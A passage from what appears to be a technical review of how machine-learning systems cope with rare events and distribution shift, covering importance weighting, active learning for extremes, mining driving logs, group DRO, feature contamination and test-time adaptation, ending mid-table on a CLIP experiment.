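With the weights, the objective is the same as under natural sampling, and the team has only reduced the noise in the part that concerns the rare event. In theory, this avoids the "false distribution shift" that Drenkow and colleagues feared from oversampling, but the effect of weights can fade as a large network trains. A model can also still do well on this objective while misreading every foggy sign. Without the weights, a rare case counts about 1,100 times as much, relative to an ordinary one, as it would with them. That makes sense if mistakes in fog are much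 more dangerous, or if the team doesn't accept that a condition's frequency should determine its importance.

If one model can get both kinds of case right, it minimises both objectives. The objectives lead to different models when the model has to trade errors on one kind of case against errors on the other. For example, a grey smear in a photograph might be fog or a dirty lens, and a model trained without the weights will too often classify it as fog.

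### Active learning for extremes

The calculation assumed that the team could recognise the rare event before sampling it, which often isn't possible. A naval engineer can describe any pattern of waves but may need a slow simulation to find out whether it puts a dangerous load on the hull. Active learning handles this by fitting a model to the simulations run so far, using the model to choose the next one, and refitting it with the result.

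A common rule is to choose the input about which the model is most uncertain. Sapsis (2019), in *Output-weighted optimal sampling for Bayesian regression and rare event statistics*, identified a weakness in it. In linear regression with a known noise level, the uncertainty that limited data adds to a prediction at input $x$ is proportional to

$$c = x^{\top} S^{-1} x,$$

where $S$ summarises the inputs sampled so far. The formula contains no outputs. The rule will therefore go on sampling an input that varies a lot even if it has no effect on the result. Sapsis proposed using the outputs already observed to favour inputs that influence the result.

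Pickering, Guth and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering and forecasting extreme events via active learning in neural operators*, applied this idea with neural networks. They train two or more networks from different random starting points. The average prediction for input $x$ is $\mu(x)$, and the disagreement between the networks gives the uncertainty $\sigma^2(x)$. The next simulation is the one with the highest value of

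$$a(x) = \frac{p_x(x)}{p_\mu(\mu(x))}\;\sigma^2(x).$$

The numerator $p_x(x)$ is the natural probability density of the input, and the denominator is the density of the predicted output. Their ratio, which Pickering and colleagues call the danger score, is high for a fairly likely input with a very unusual predicted output. Suppose two waves are equally likely and equally uncertain, and their predicted outputs have densities of 0.5 and 0.0005. The wave with the more unusual output scores 1,000 times higher. If it were also 1,000 times less likely to occur, the two scores would be equal.

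One experiment applied the method to a simple epidemic model in which two random parameters control the infection rate. It started with three simulations and added one at a time. After 50 rounds, the estimated distribution of infections was close to the true one, with a normalised error below 0.001. The method did not explore one region with very high infections because the inputs there were so improbable. Skipping such regions saves simulations if the input probabilities are right, but it could mean overlooking a disaster if they are wrong.

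A harder experiment simulated rogue waves, using 20 random variables to describe the starting wave. The method used up to 5,000 simulations, in batches of 50, and closely reproduced the distribution of peak heights in a test set of 100,000. Sampling evenly and sampling by uncertainty alone both did worse, and their errors grew with more data. Pickering and colleagues say the method cuts the number of samples from ten million to about a hundred, which is hard to reconcile with the 5,000 simulations in this experiment.

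The most informative starting waves were not especially large. Most were within about two standard deviations of the average but close to an instability that could make them grow. This is a problem for simpler plans that look for extreme inputs. *Time-variant reliability using time-dependent surrogate models* (2026) generates 20,000 candidate inputs, then selects a subset whose peak amplitudes are evenly spread from smallest to largest before running the computationally demanding model. This covers strong inputs much better than random selection does and needs no trained model to guide it. In the rogue-wave problem, however, it would use many of its simulations on waves that were already large.

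Pickering and colleagues report similar results whether or not the initial simulations included extremes. Chang and Sapsis (2025), in *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning*, are less optimistic, although Sapsis worked on both papers. They write that without initial extremes, active learning explores at random until it finds one. Both accounts can be true, because random exploration may be enough when moderately unusual waves lead to extremes but could take far too long when only a tiny region of inputs produces them.

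Chang and Sapsis also prove a limit for data that contains no extremes. For a model that fits ordinary cases better than extreme ones, they show that

$$W_1 \;\geq\; (1 - C)\,\left|\int_E \big(y(x) - \hat{y}(x)\big)\,d\mu(x)\right|.$$

$W_1$ is the distance between the true and predicted distributions of outputs. $E$ is the set of inputs with extreme results, $\mu$ is the natural distribution of inputs, and $y$ and $\hat{y}$ are the true and predicted outputs. $C$ is the net error on ordinary inputs divided by the net error on extreme ones, and is less than one. Fitting ordinary cases better cannot remove the error that comes from missing the extreme ones.

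Their remedy is to train the model to match known statistics as well as the data. A theory of waves, or a set of unlabelled measurements, may show how often peaks of each height occur even if the training examples include no high peaks. The model can then generate extremes that were not in the training examples. These extremes will be only as realistic as the assumed distribution, which the analyst sometimes has to guess.

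Thiel, Bello-Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aware Ensemble Conditioning for Data-Limited Emulation of Extreme Events*, look for warning signs of extremes in a short run from an accurate simulator. They keep a fast, inaccurate simulator close to this run and add small random disturbances to several copies of it. Where the copies spread apart quickly, the system is unstable and an extreme is more likely. They give a summary of this spread to a network that corrects the fast simulator. In a model of large-scale fluid flow, this network estimated the frequency of high values better, on average, than a network that lacked the summary but had 20 times as much data from the accurate simulator. Information about how extremes develop can thus replace a lot of sampling, but this method needs a simulator, and there is no comparable one for a photograph of a stop sign.

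### The curse of rarity

Driving combines rare events with many variables. Dangerous events are so infrequent that most driving data contains almost no information about them, a problem Liu and Feng (2024) call the "curse of rarity" in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. The problem gets worse as cars improve, because safer cars have fewer dangerous moments to learn from. In safety-critical perception, common cases often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, whereas existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below 1,000 to one.

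Liu and Feng explain the effect on training with a theorem about gradients, which determine how a network changes at each step. Let $Y_i$ be one component of the gradient for example $i$, and let $B$ be the set of rare, critical examples. Training normally averages over all $n$ examples in a batch. The alternative ignores the ordinary ones but still divides by $n$:

$$\tilde{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i, \qquad \hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i\,\mathbb{1}[x_i \in B].$$

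Assume that the gradients of ordinary examples cancel out on average, so that both estimates have the same mean $\mu$. Assume also that squared gradients are the same size, on average, in rare and ordinary cases. Then

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{P(B)\,\mathbb{E}[Y^2] - \mu^2}{n} \;\leq\; P(B)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y^2] - \mu^2}{n} = P(B)\,\text{Var}(\tilde{\mu}).$$

If one example in 10,000 is critical, ignoring the rest reduces the variance by a factor of at least 10,000. Liu and Feng say the variance of ordinary training grows exponentially with rarity, which they measure as $-\log_{10} P(B)$. This means that the variance, relative to that of an estimate using only the critical examples, grows in inverse proportion to the event's probability.

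The assumptions suit some tasks better than others. A network learning to read signs gets useful gradients from clear images, and these cancel out only once it reads such images well. Liu and Feng expect the assumption about gradient size to hold best at the beginning of training, when a sign reader would not yet meet the assumption that ordinary gradients cancel out. They add that neither assumption has to hold exactly. Filtering removes noise from ordinary cases but doesn't add rare ones. A batch of 10,000 examples still contains about one critical case, so the team still has to collect the rare cases.

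### Training on safety-critical moments

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) combined filtering with importance sampling. They trained the simulated traffic around a self-driving car, not the car's own driving software. In a preliminary experiment, a network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and received a reward of 20 if the car crashed and nothing otherwise. Each vehicle had 33 possible actions every tenth of a second. Feng and colleagues removed the time steps when a crash could not happen, which were 99.3% of the total, and joined the rest together. The network then learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress. The task suits the theorem because manoeuvres far from any possible crash do not affect the reward.

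In the main experiments, the surrounding vehicles drove naturally except at selected moments, when one of them made a hostile manoeuvre with a learned probability. Each test covered 400 metres of a two-lane highway. The crash rate per test rose about 20,000-fold, from $1.58 \times 10^{-7}$ in natural traffic to $3.21 \times 10^{-3}$ in the hostile traffic. Feng and colleagues then weighted each crash by its probability in natural traffic divided by its probability in the hostile traffic. The weighted crash rate matched the natural rate within the precision of the tests.

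Estimating that rate to within 30% took an average of 91,000 tests in the hostile traffic, compared with 190 million in natural traffic. This 2,100-fold reduction is only about a tenth as large as the increase in crash frequency, because the crashes had unequal weights. Natural traffic would produce about 30 crashes in 190 million tests, all counting equally. The hostile traffic produces about 290 in 91,000 tests, but some count much more than others, so more crashes are needed for the same precision.

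Feng and colleagues also put a real car on two test tracks, where it reacted to virtual traffic. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million each in natural traffic for the same precision. These are the strongest driving results for importance weights, but they concern measurement, and Feng and colleagues left training cars on the simulated near misses to future work. They varied the manoeuvres of other vehicles and the layout of the road, but not the weather.

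### Mining fleet logs

A company with millions of recorded miles can search them for real rare events, but it is hard to tell a computer what to look for. One early rule picked out unusual vehicles and pedestrians by their size. In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022), this rule helped a detector with large vehicles but probably missed other kinds of rarity, and overall performance was lower than with broader methods. The best results came from combining signals from the data with signals from the model. When this was used with a method for learning from unlabelled footage, the detector performed as well on both common and rare objects as one trained on a fully labelled dataset, with as little as 16% of the human labels. Instead of size, *VLMine* (2024) uses keywords that a model that processes images and language produces for each frame, and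 it counts frames with uncommon keywords as rare.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger search by Waymo, a driverless taxi company. The team looked for difficult scenarios in logs covering 6,391,012 miles. Their triggers used automatic labels for the position, movement and predicted path of everything around the car to find events such as a cyclist losing control, a pedestrian crossing in poor visibility, an emergency vehicle blocking the road, or furniture lying in it. The team also used the language model Gemini to search for particular unusual objects.

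The triggers selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the total. Human reviewers kept about 30% of that, leaving roughly 0.03% of the original driving. The published dataset has 4,021 segments in 11 categories. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated its scenes as rarer than those in other driving datasets, but this is weak confirmation because a Gemini model had helped choose some of the scenes.

It is harder to establish whether training on such scenes makes a car drive better. Xu, Lin and colleagues had people rate three possible paths in each scene from 0 to 10. A model's score depends on the ratings of the paths closest to the one it chooses, with a minimum of 4. On an internal test of similar scenarios, fine-tuning a baseline on the new training segments raised its score from 7.14 to 7.22. Adding views from more cameras then raised it to 7.30, and sampling several answers raised it to 7.39. The gain from the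 rare scenes was small and no larger than the gains from the other two changes. The comparison also did not include a model fine-tuned on the same amount of ordinary driving, so the 0.08-point gain may have come from extra training rather than from the rare scenes.

Other teams have since trained on the dataset. A model trained only on its segments scored 7.74 on the public leaderboard. Another, which also trained on a second driving dataset and used the benchmark's own score as a reward, scored 7.99. *HERMES* (2026) adds labels for long-tail scenarios and evaluates a driving model on them. The models differ in too many ways for their results to show how much the choice of scenes contributed.

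### Events outside the search

The main objection to targeted collection is that a search finds only what its trigger or simulator can describe. The size rule found unusually large vehicles, and the simulated traffic of Feng and colleagues could never reveal a failure caused by fog. Waymo's triggers depend on automatic labels, so if the labelling system misses a pedestrian in fog, the trigger for pedestrians in poor visibility may not activate. Waymo's reviewers could catch false alarms but not missed events, because they saw only the miles that the triggers had selected. If 0.03% of the other 99.9% of miles contained overlooked events, that would be about 1,900 miles, almost as many as the search found.

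A model trained and tested on scenes selected by the same triggers may also look better prepared than it is. The Waymo test set includes cities absent from the training set, so it checks whether the model can handle new places, but not whether it can handle kinds of events that the triggers leave out.

One reply is to use triggers that respond to consequences, such as hard braking, which marks a dangerous moment whatever caused it. Liu and Feng also mention Tesla's proposal for a "shadow mode", which compares the human driver's actions with what the driving software would have done, though they found no published details. A disagreement can reveal a problem that no engineer had listed. The comparison fails when the driver and the software overlook the same hazard, which is more likely in dense fog.

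Descriptions can also change after the data arrives. A team that keeps its raw logs can search them again with new words once somebody thinks of a new hazard. Work on language models shows why the original sampling plan still matters. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, used importance sampling to find unusual text from a small model trained on children's stories. They sampled from

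$$p_\lambda(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{-\lambda\phi(x)},$$

where $\phi$ is a score chosen in advance, such as reading difficulty, and $\lambda$ sets the strength and direction of the bias. Deliberate practice steers image generation with a formula of the same form, using the classifier's uncertainty as the score. Samples that favour hard-to-read stories may be of little use to someone who later wants to study violent ones.

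*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that stays valid when the definition of the rare event changes. The method starts many responses, pauses them at intervals and groups them by how likely they seem to lead to the event. It then copies responses in small groups and removes some from large ones, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps its total weight. If 98 of 100 equally weighted responses look harmless and two look risky, it might continue with 50 of each. Each harmless response would then weigh 0.0196 and each risky one 0.0004. The estimated probability of an event is correct on average however the responses are grouped, so the same samples can be used with a new definition. But the grouping determines how precise the estimate is, and a grouping designed for one event may not help with another.

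The most general reply is to reserve part of the budget for a random sample. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the data comes from the natural distribution $p$ and the rest from a targeted search $s$, then

$$q(x) = \varepsilon\,p(x) + (1-\varepsilon)\,s(x), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \leq \frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

If a tenth of the footage is chosen at random, no weight exceeds ten, and every condition on the road has some chance of appearing. Reviewers could also use the random footage to estimate how many events the triggers miss. But they would need about 30 million independent clips to have a 95% chance of seeing a condition that affects one clip in ten million. Dense fog is rare enough that a random sample could miss it, but a team that already knows about it can collect footage when fog is forecast.

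## The case for changing the training method

Advocates of changing the training method argue that better data is not enough. Even after a team has collected foggy images, a model trained to minimise average loss may learn little from them, or memorise them without improving on new ones. Some advocates would change the loss so that rare cases count for more, and others would let the model keep adapting after training.

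### Rare corruptions in RobustCLEVR

Drenkow and Unberath tested whether a small share of corrupted images makes a model more robust. They used six methods that learn to divide a computer-rendered scene into objects without labels, partly by reconstructing the picture. For each method, they trained one model on 50,000 clean scenes and another on 50,000 scenes in which each corruption affected 1% of the images, or about 500. They scored how well a model's outline of an object matched the true one by dividing the area the two outlines share by the area they cover together.

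The last two columns below average the scores for seven corruption types, with mild cases more common than severe ones.

| Method | Clean test, clean training | Clean test, 1% corruptions in training | Corrupted test, clean training | Corrupted test, 1% corruptions in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENESISv2 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 19.1% | 17.5% |
| GNM | 55.0% | 54.3% | 38.4% | 36.0% |
| IODINE | 64.7% | 28.8% | 43.7% | 23.9% |
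| SPACE | 12.3% | 73.2% | 12.3% | 51.7% |
| SPAIR | 71.6% | 70.8% | 48.4% | 54.7% |
| eMORL | 41.1% | 19.7% | 31.1% | 17.3% |

Drenkow and Unberath concluded that the corrupted images generally made the models less robust, except for SPACE. They suggest that corrupted images contain less information about the objects than the clean ones they replace. A model that learns by reconstruction may also learn to reproduce the corruption, which does not help it find objects.

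The scores fit this reading poorly. IODINE and eMORL lost more than half of their scores on clean images, so they got worse at finding objects in general. IODINE kept a larger share of its clean score under corruption, 83% instead of 67%. After clean training, SPACE scored 12.3% on every test, so that run had evidently failed to separate objects at all. SPAIR improved on corrupted images, mainly because its score for gamma, a distortion of brightness, rose from 29.0% to 62.4%.

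Chance differences between training runs could explain the largest changes, because Drenkow and Unberath trained only one model per condition in this experiment. They took their code for the six methods from *ClevrTex* (2021), which reports three runs of each method on similar clean scenes. The standard deviation between those runs was 18 points for IODINE, 23 for eMORL and 13 for SPACE, but only about four for GNM and SPAIR. In their other experiments, Drenkow and Unberath trained three models per method and reported the best one. Their best eMORL model there, trained without any corrupted data, scored about 20% on clean images, which is no better than the model in the table that corrupted data seemed to damage.

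GNM and SPAIR therefore offer the most useful comparisons. On five of the seven corruption types, neither changed by more than one point. On gamma, SPAIR gained 33 points while GNM fell from 49.3% to 36.7%. If these differences persist across more runs, the same share of corrupted images can help one method and harm another. The experiment gives some evidence that the training method matters, but very little that rare corruptions in the data do harm.

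### Why importance weights can fade

A simple way to give rare images more influence on training is to multiply their loss by an importance weight, the same correction that testers use after oversampling rare events. With a weight of 100, one foggy image counts as much as 100 clear ones. But if the model can fit every training example, the weight may eventually make no difference.

Suppose that a classifier has to separate two points on a line, a rare example at $x = 1$ and an ordinary example of another class at $x = -1$. It computes the score $ax + b$ and chooses the rare class if the score is positive. If the rare example has weight $w$, the loss is

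$$w\log\left(1 + e^{-(a+b)}\right) + \log\left(1 + e^{-(a-b)}\right).$$

The boundary between the classes is at $x = -b/a$, where the score is zero. When $a$ is large, the loss is lowest at $b \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\ln w$, which puts the boundary at

$$x \approx -\frac{\ln w}{2a}.$$

With a weight of 100 and $a = 10$, the boundary is at $-0.23$, so the rare class gets more than half of the space between the points. But the model already classifies both points correctly, and training can always lower the loss by increasing $a$. At $a = 100$ the boundary is at $-0.023$, and it keeps moving towards zero, where it would be without the weight. The weight has a lasting effect only if the model must accept some errors, as with the grey smear that could be fog or a dirty lens.

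Byrd and Lipton (2018) found similar behaviour in deep networks in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. The weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs early in training, but had no clear effect after 1,000 passes through the data. Majority votes of networks with different weights agreed about as often (82%) as single networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%). Mislabelling 5% of the training images did not restore the effect, because the networks could memorise the wrong labels too.

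Early stopping preserves the effect by ending training while the boundary is still off-centre. An L2 penalty, which adds the squared size of the network's parameters to the loss, preserves some of it by stopping $a$ from growing without limit. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals, also helped, but Byrd and Lipton could not establish why. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not help.

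If a team using these remedies chooses a weight of 100 because it considers mistakes in fog 100 times as serious, the boundary it gets will also depend on the L2 penalty and the length of training. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later provided a formal theory of the weights' fading effect. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) summarises the findings for training of limited length, where the benefit of weighting depends on how the weights affect the margin between classes and how well they balance the training and target distributions.

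Repeating a rare image 100 times is equivalent to giving it a weight of 100, so simple oversampling has the same limit. Removing common images, however, can move the boundary, because it can remove the examples that determine it. Byrd and Lipton found that removing images of one class changed the networks' predictions, and that weighting the loss to compensate did not reverse the change. For a network that fits its whole training set, which images the set contains therefore matters more than how often each one appears.

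But the effect can take a long time to fade. A language model in the same study needed more than 100 passes through the data before its predictions settled, while developers usually fine-tune such models for three or four passes. Models that see billions of web images only a few times probably stop far short of this point. That would explain how rebalancing by cluster could improve accuracy on rare categories even when the sampler repeated some images.

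### Group distributionally robust optimisation

A fixed weight also requires a guess about how much attention each condition needs. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts the weights during training. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training data into groups, which could be signs in clear air and signs in fog. They then look for the model with the lowest loss on its worst group:

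$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta\; \max_g\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\hat P_g$ for the training examples in group $g$, and $\ell$ for the loss. The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. It multiplies the weight by $e^{\eta \ell_g}$, where $\ell_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ controls how fast the weights change, then rescales all the weights to add up to one. It scales the group's gradient by the new weight before updating the model.

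Suppose the two groups start with equal weights, the loss is 0.1 in clear air and 2 in fog, and $\eta$ is 0.5. After one adjustment to each group, fog has a weight of 0.72. If the model later does better in fog than in clear air, the weights start to move back.

Group DRO has the same weakness as importance weights. If a network fits every training example, its loss is close to zero in every group, and the algorithm has nothing left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated this by training networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with few blond men. With the usual settings, the networks correctly classified nearly all the training images but only 41.1% of the worst test group, with or without group DRO. An L2 penalty 1,000 times as strong as usual raised this figure to 86.7% with group DRO but lowered it to 37.8% with ordinary training.

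With each method tuned, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA, but lowered average accuracy by 3.5 and 2.0 points. Sampling every group equally often did nearly as well, with worst-group accuracy of 88.0% and 83.3%. Group DRO had a clearer advantage on MultiNLI, where a model must decide whether one sentence contradicts another and may rely too much on words such as "never". Worst-group accuracy there was 77.7% with group DRO, 66.4% with ordinary training and 64.8% with equal sampling.

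A model also overfits small groups more easily, so Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant chosen by tuning. The smallest Waterbirds group has 56 images and the largest has about 3,500, so the added term is about eight times as large for the smallest group. With a strong L2 penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

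### Balancing the data instead

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, questioned whether these datasets needed such an elaborate method. They compared group DRO with two simpler methods, sampling the groups equally often and discarding data until every group was as small as the smallest. They tuned every method using a validation set with group labels, and added CivilComments, which tests whether a model can recognise toxic comments. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

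| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Equal sampling | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Equal-sized groups | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO's higher average comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, training on equal-sized groups averaged 82.2% and group DRO averaged 81.3%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the misleading words in MultiNLI affect only a small part of the data, so balancing the groups discards many useful examples to correct a mild problem.

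The Waterbirds result is striking because cutting each of the four groups to 56 images leaves only 224 of the 4,795 training images. Discarding data also made worst-group accuracy less sensitive to training settings. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak L2 penalties and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points with equal-sized groups, 10.3 with group DRO and 12 with equal sampling. The example of the two points would suggest this, since removing examples can move the boundary even in a network that fits all its training data.

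Tuning also mattered a lot. Ordinary training reached 85.5% on Waterbirds here, compared with 63.7% in the earlier study, probably because Idrissi and colleagues searched a wider range of settings. When they chose settings by average accuracy, as a team without group labels would have to, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A team may therefore gain more from a few hundred carefully labelled foggy images for validation than from a new training objective.

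Both studies used groups that were small but not extremely rare. The smallest Waterbirds group makes up 1.2% of the training set. If a dataset had only ten foggy images, a team that cut the clear images to match would have 20 images left. Group DRO would keep the clear images, but the model would still have only ten foggy images to learn from. Neither method can protect a condition that nobody has defined as a group.

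Later theory explains some of these results and casts doubt on others. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data to balance the groups can lower worst-group error for a linear classifier when the data has heavy tails (extreme values are fairly common). *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a label that depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is informative alone. The number of examples that normally lets a small network learn this rule is not enough when a simpler clue usually gives the right answer. The paper warns that many methods for protecting small groups rest on shaky assumptions, for example that the network has learned the correct feature but gives it too little influence.

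Training may put little pressure on a model to learn that feature. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that examples the model already fits well have very small gradients, so the model stops learning other ways to recognise them. The paper proposes training a network, identifying the directions in its parameters that matter most, and training again while blocking updates in those directions. This makes the network learn other features. The method worked on a difficult test problem, but it is not yet known whether it works for larger networks.

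### Feature contamination

Features can fail to transfer for reasons other than shortcuts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Feature Contamination* that networks also learn background features uncorrelated with the label. In their theory, a network with one hidden layer learns to separate two classes. The training data has core features, which depend on the label, and background features, which do not. Each hidden neuron adds up its inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise.

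During training, many neurons come to respond to one class and stay silent for the other. For such a neuron, the push towards background feature $j$ is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{1}_{\text{own class}} - \mathbb{1}_{\text{other class}})\;\mathbb{1}_{\text{neuron active}}\;z_j\big],$$

where $z_j$ is the strength of the feature in the image. Let $z_j$ be the brightness of the background, with an average of 0.5 in both classes. If the neuron is active for 95% of its own class and 5% of the other, regardless of brightness, the expression equals $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.95 - 0.05) \times 0.5 = 0.225$. The neuron therefore learns to respond to brightness as well as to the shape of the sign. In a linear network, every neuron passes on its total for both classes, so the two contributions cancel out.

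A neuron that responds to both a sign's shape and its background does no harm while the background stays the same. Suppose that the shape adds 0.6 to the neuron's total and the usual background adds 0.8. If an unfamiliar background subtracts 0.8 instead, the total is $-0.2$ and the neuron outputs zero, so the network loses the evidence of the shape even though the shape is still visible. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the error becomes very small on the training distribution but stays large on the shifted distribution.

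They also trained new networks of the same design as CLIP to reproduce its internal representations of images, then compared simple classifiers that used the copied and the original representations. The copies did about as well as the originals on the training distribution, but on shifted versions of ImageNet they closed only about half of the gap in effective robustness between standard models and CLIP.

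Zhang and colleagues argue that shortcuts in CLIP's representations cannot explain this gap, because they should affect the copy and the original alike. But the copies were trained without CLIP's original data, and two networks can agree on familiar images and still differ on others. So the gap is also compatible with Fang and colleagues' finding that CLIP's robustness comes from its training distribution. Zhang and colleagues themselves conjecture that varied pretraining reduces contamination by making background features easier to separate from the rest.

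The evidence from deep networks is suggestive. When Zhang and colleagues added red borders to small photographs at random, independently of the label, visualisations of the network's features showed clear changes in colour. The theorem, however, applies to a small network and to backgrounds whose values never occur in training. It does not establish how many examples of fog would prevent the problem. Restricting training to directions that contain only core features might remedy it, but nobody can reliably find those directions without already knowing the core features.

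Standard corruption tests can also miss a network's failure to transfer to new classes. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) trained networks on ten classes of small photographs while varying how strongly training changed their features. As feature learning became stronger, the features first became more useful for new classes, then much less useful. Accuracy on corrupted images of the original classes did not show the same sharp drop.

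### Adapting at test time

Drenkow and colleagues noticed that nearly all the methods in their 2021 review rely on one fixed set of parameters to handle every corruption. They suggested models that adapt while in use, for example through feedback connections. Much of the later research has instead used unlabeled test images to adjust the parameters of ordinary networks.

Batch normalisation makes this fairly easy. It replaces an internal signal $h$ with

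$$\gamma\,\frac{h - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the signal's mean and standard deviation in the training data, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. If fog raises the mean from 2 to 5 and $\sigma$ is 1, the normalised signal averages 3 where the next layer expects 0. Recomputing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from a batch of foggy images corrects this. A method called TENT goes further and adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to lower the average entropy of the model's predictions, which makes them more confident.

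Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested both methods on CIFAR-10-C. Recomputing the statistics raised average accuracy by 12.2 points and TENT raised it by 13.3, so most of TENT's gain required no further learning. At the highest severity, TENT raised accuracy from 56.5% to 81.4%. The average gain was 28 points for noise but five for weather. Each method lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75 conditions, including the mildest fog, where the original model was already at least 90% accurate.

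Making a model more confident helps only if it becomes more confident in the right answers. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) measures this with

$$\tilde\alpha = \frac{\langle \nabla \ell_{\text{ent}},\, \nabla \ell_{\text{ce}}\rangle}{\lVert \nabla \ell_{\text{ce}}\rVert^2},$$

where $\ell_{\text{ent}}$ is the entropy and $\ell_{\text{ce}}$ the ordinary classification loss. If $\tilde\alpha$ is positive, a small step that lowers the entropy also lowers the classification loss. It was positive on average for three corruption benchmarks, and TENT improved accuracy on all 15 corruption types in each. A negative value went with collapse. But calculating $\tilde\alpha$ requires the correct labels, so a car on the road could not use it to decide whether to adapt.

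These tests also suit adaptation unusually well. Guha Majumdar and Saha used batches of 200 images that all had the same corruption at the same severity. A car driving through fog would collect many foggy frames, but they might all show one street. A single foggy image among 199 clear ones would barely change the batch's statistics. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) lists harder, more realistic settings in which images arrive one at a time, several shifts occur together, or the mix of classes changes. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, adds that researchers know less about real conditions because they rely on artificial corruptions, and that most tests include tens of shifts at most.

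Adaptation also takes time. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, measured its value when images arrive on a fixed schedule and the system skips any that it cannot process in time:

$$U = \frac{\text{batches processed}}{\text{batches received}} \times \text{accuracy on processed batches}.$$

An ordinary ResNet-50 reportedly reaches 18% accuracy on corrupted images. A method that processes only half of the batches would need 36% accuracy on that half to match it. Under this and two other kinds of time pressure, the method that was usually best without time limits lost 211 of 240 comparisons, and no method was consistently best.

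When rare cases arrive one at a time, a model has to adapt to a single image, which *The Illusion of Progress?* (2025) calls episodic adaptation. A common approach with vision-language models is to make many crops of the image, keep those with the most confident predictions and update the model to fit them. An audit, *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026), found that the update added no measurable benefit and that confidence was a poor guide to which crop to trust.

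Test-time training, which continues to train a model for the task at hand, has given a more hopeful result for large models. *Specialization after Generalization* (Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) argues that even large models lack the capacity to represent every concept well at once, so further training can help by concentrating on the few concepts a task needs. Experiments with images and language showed gains even when the test data came from the training distribution. If the same holds for rare conditions, a model could learn about fog in general and specialise when fog appears, though it would still need suitable examples or another training signal.

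## Whether larger datasets and augmentation reach real rare cases

A model that adapts to fog must still have learned something about fog from its training data. Larger datasets and augmentation are the usual ways to teach it. Critics of larger datasets make several claims that are easy to confuse:

- Scale fails: extra data does not help with rare conditions.
- Scale works only by inclusion: extra data helps when it happens to contain the rare condition, and gives a model no general ability to cope with unfamiliar ones.
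- Scale is wasteful: larger datasets do include rare conditions, but most of their size goes on common ones.

A car manufacturer should stop enlarging its dataset if larger datasets fail to cover rare cases. If scale is merely wasteful, a larger dataset will work, but the manufacturer will overpay for it.

### CLIP without the drawings

CLIP recognises objects in sketches and paintings far better than models trained on ImageNet. It might have learned this from photographs alone, or from the many drawings in its web training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* describes an experiment that retrained CLIP from scratch without the drawings.

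The researchers labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, ambiguous or renditions (sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified textures). They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these images and ran them on a collection of 200 million. They kept only images that a classifier sorted with high confidence, setting the threshold so that 98% of its choices on validation images were right. This gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They cleaned the test sets the same way, because many of these also mixed natural images with renditions. In one test set of paintings, about a tenth of the images they checked were natural.

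They then trained the same model on four datasets of about 57 million images each. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests.

| Training images | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
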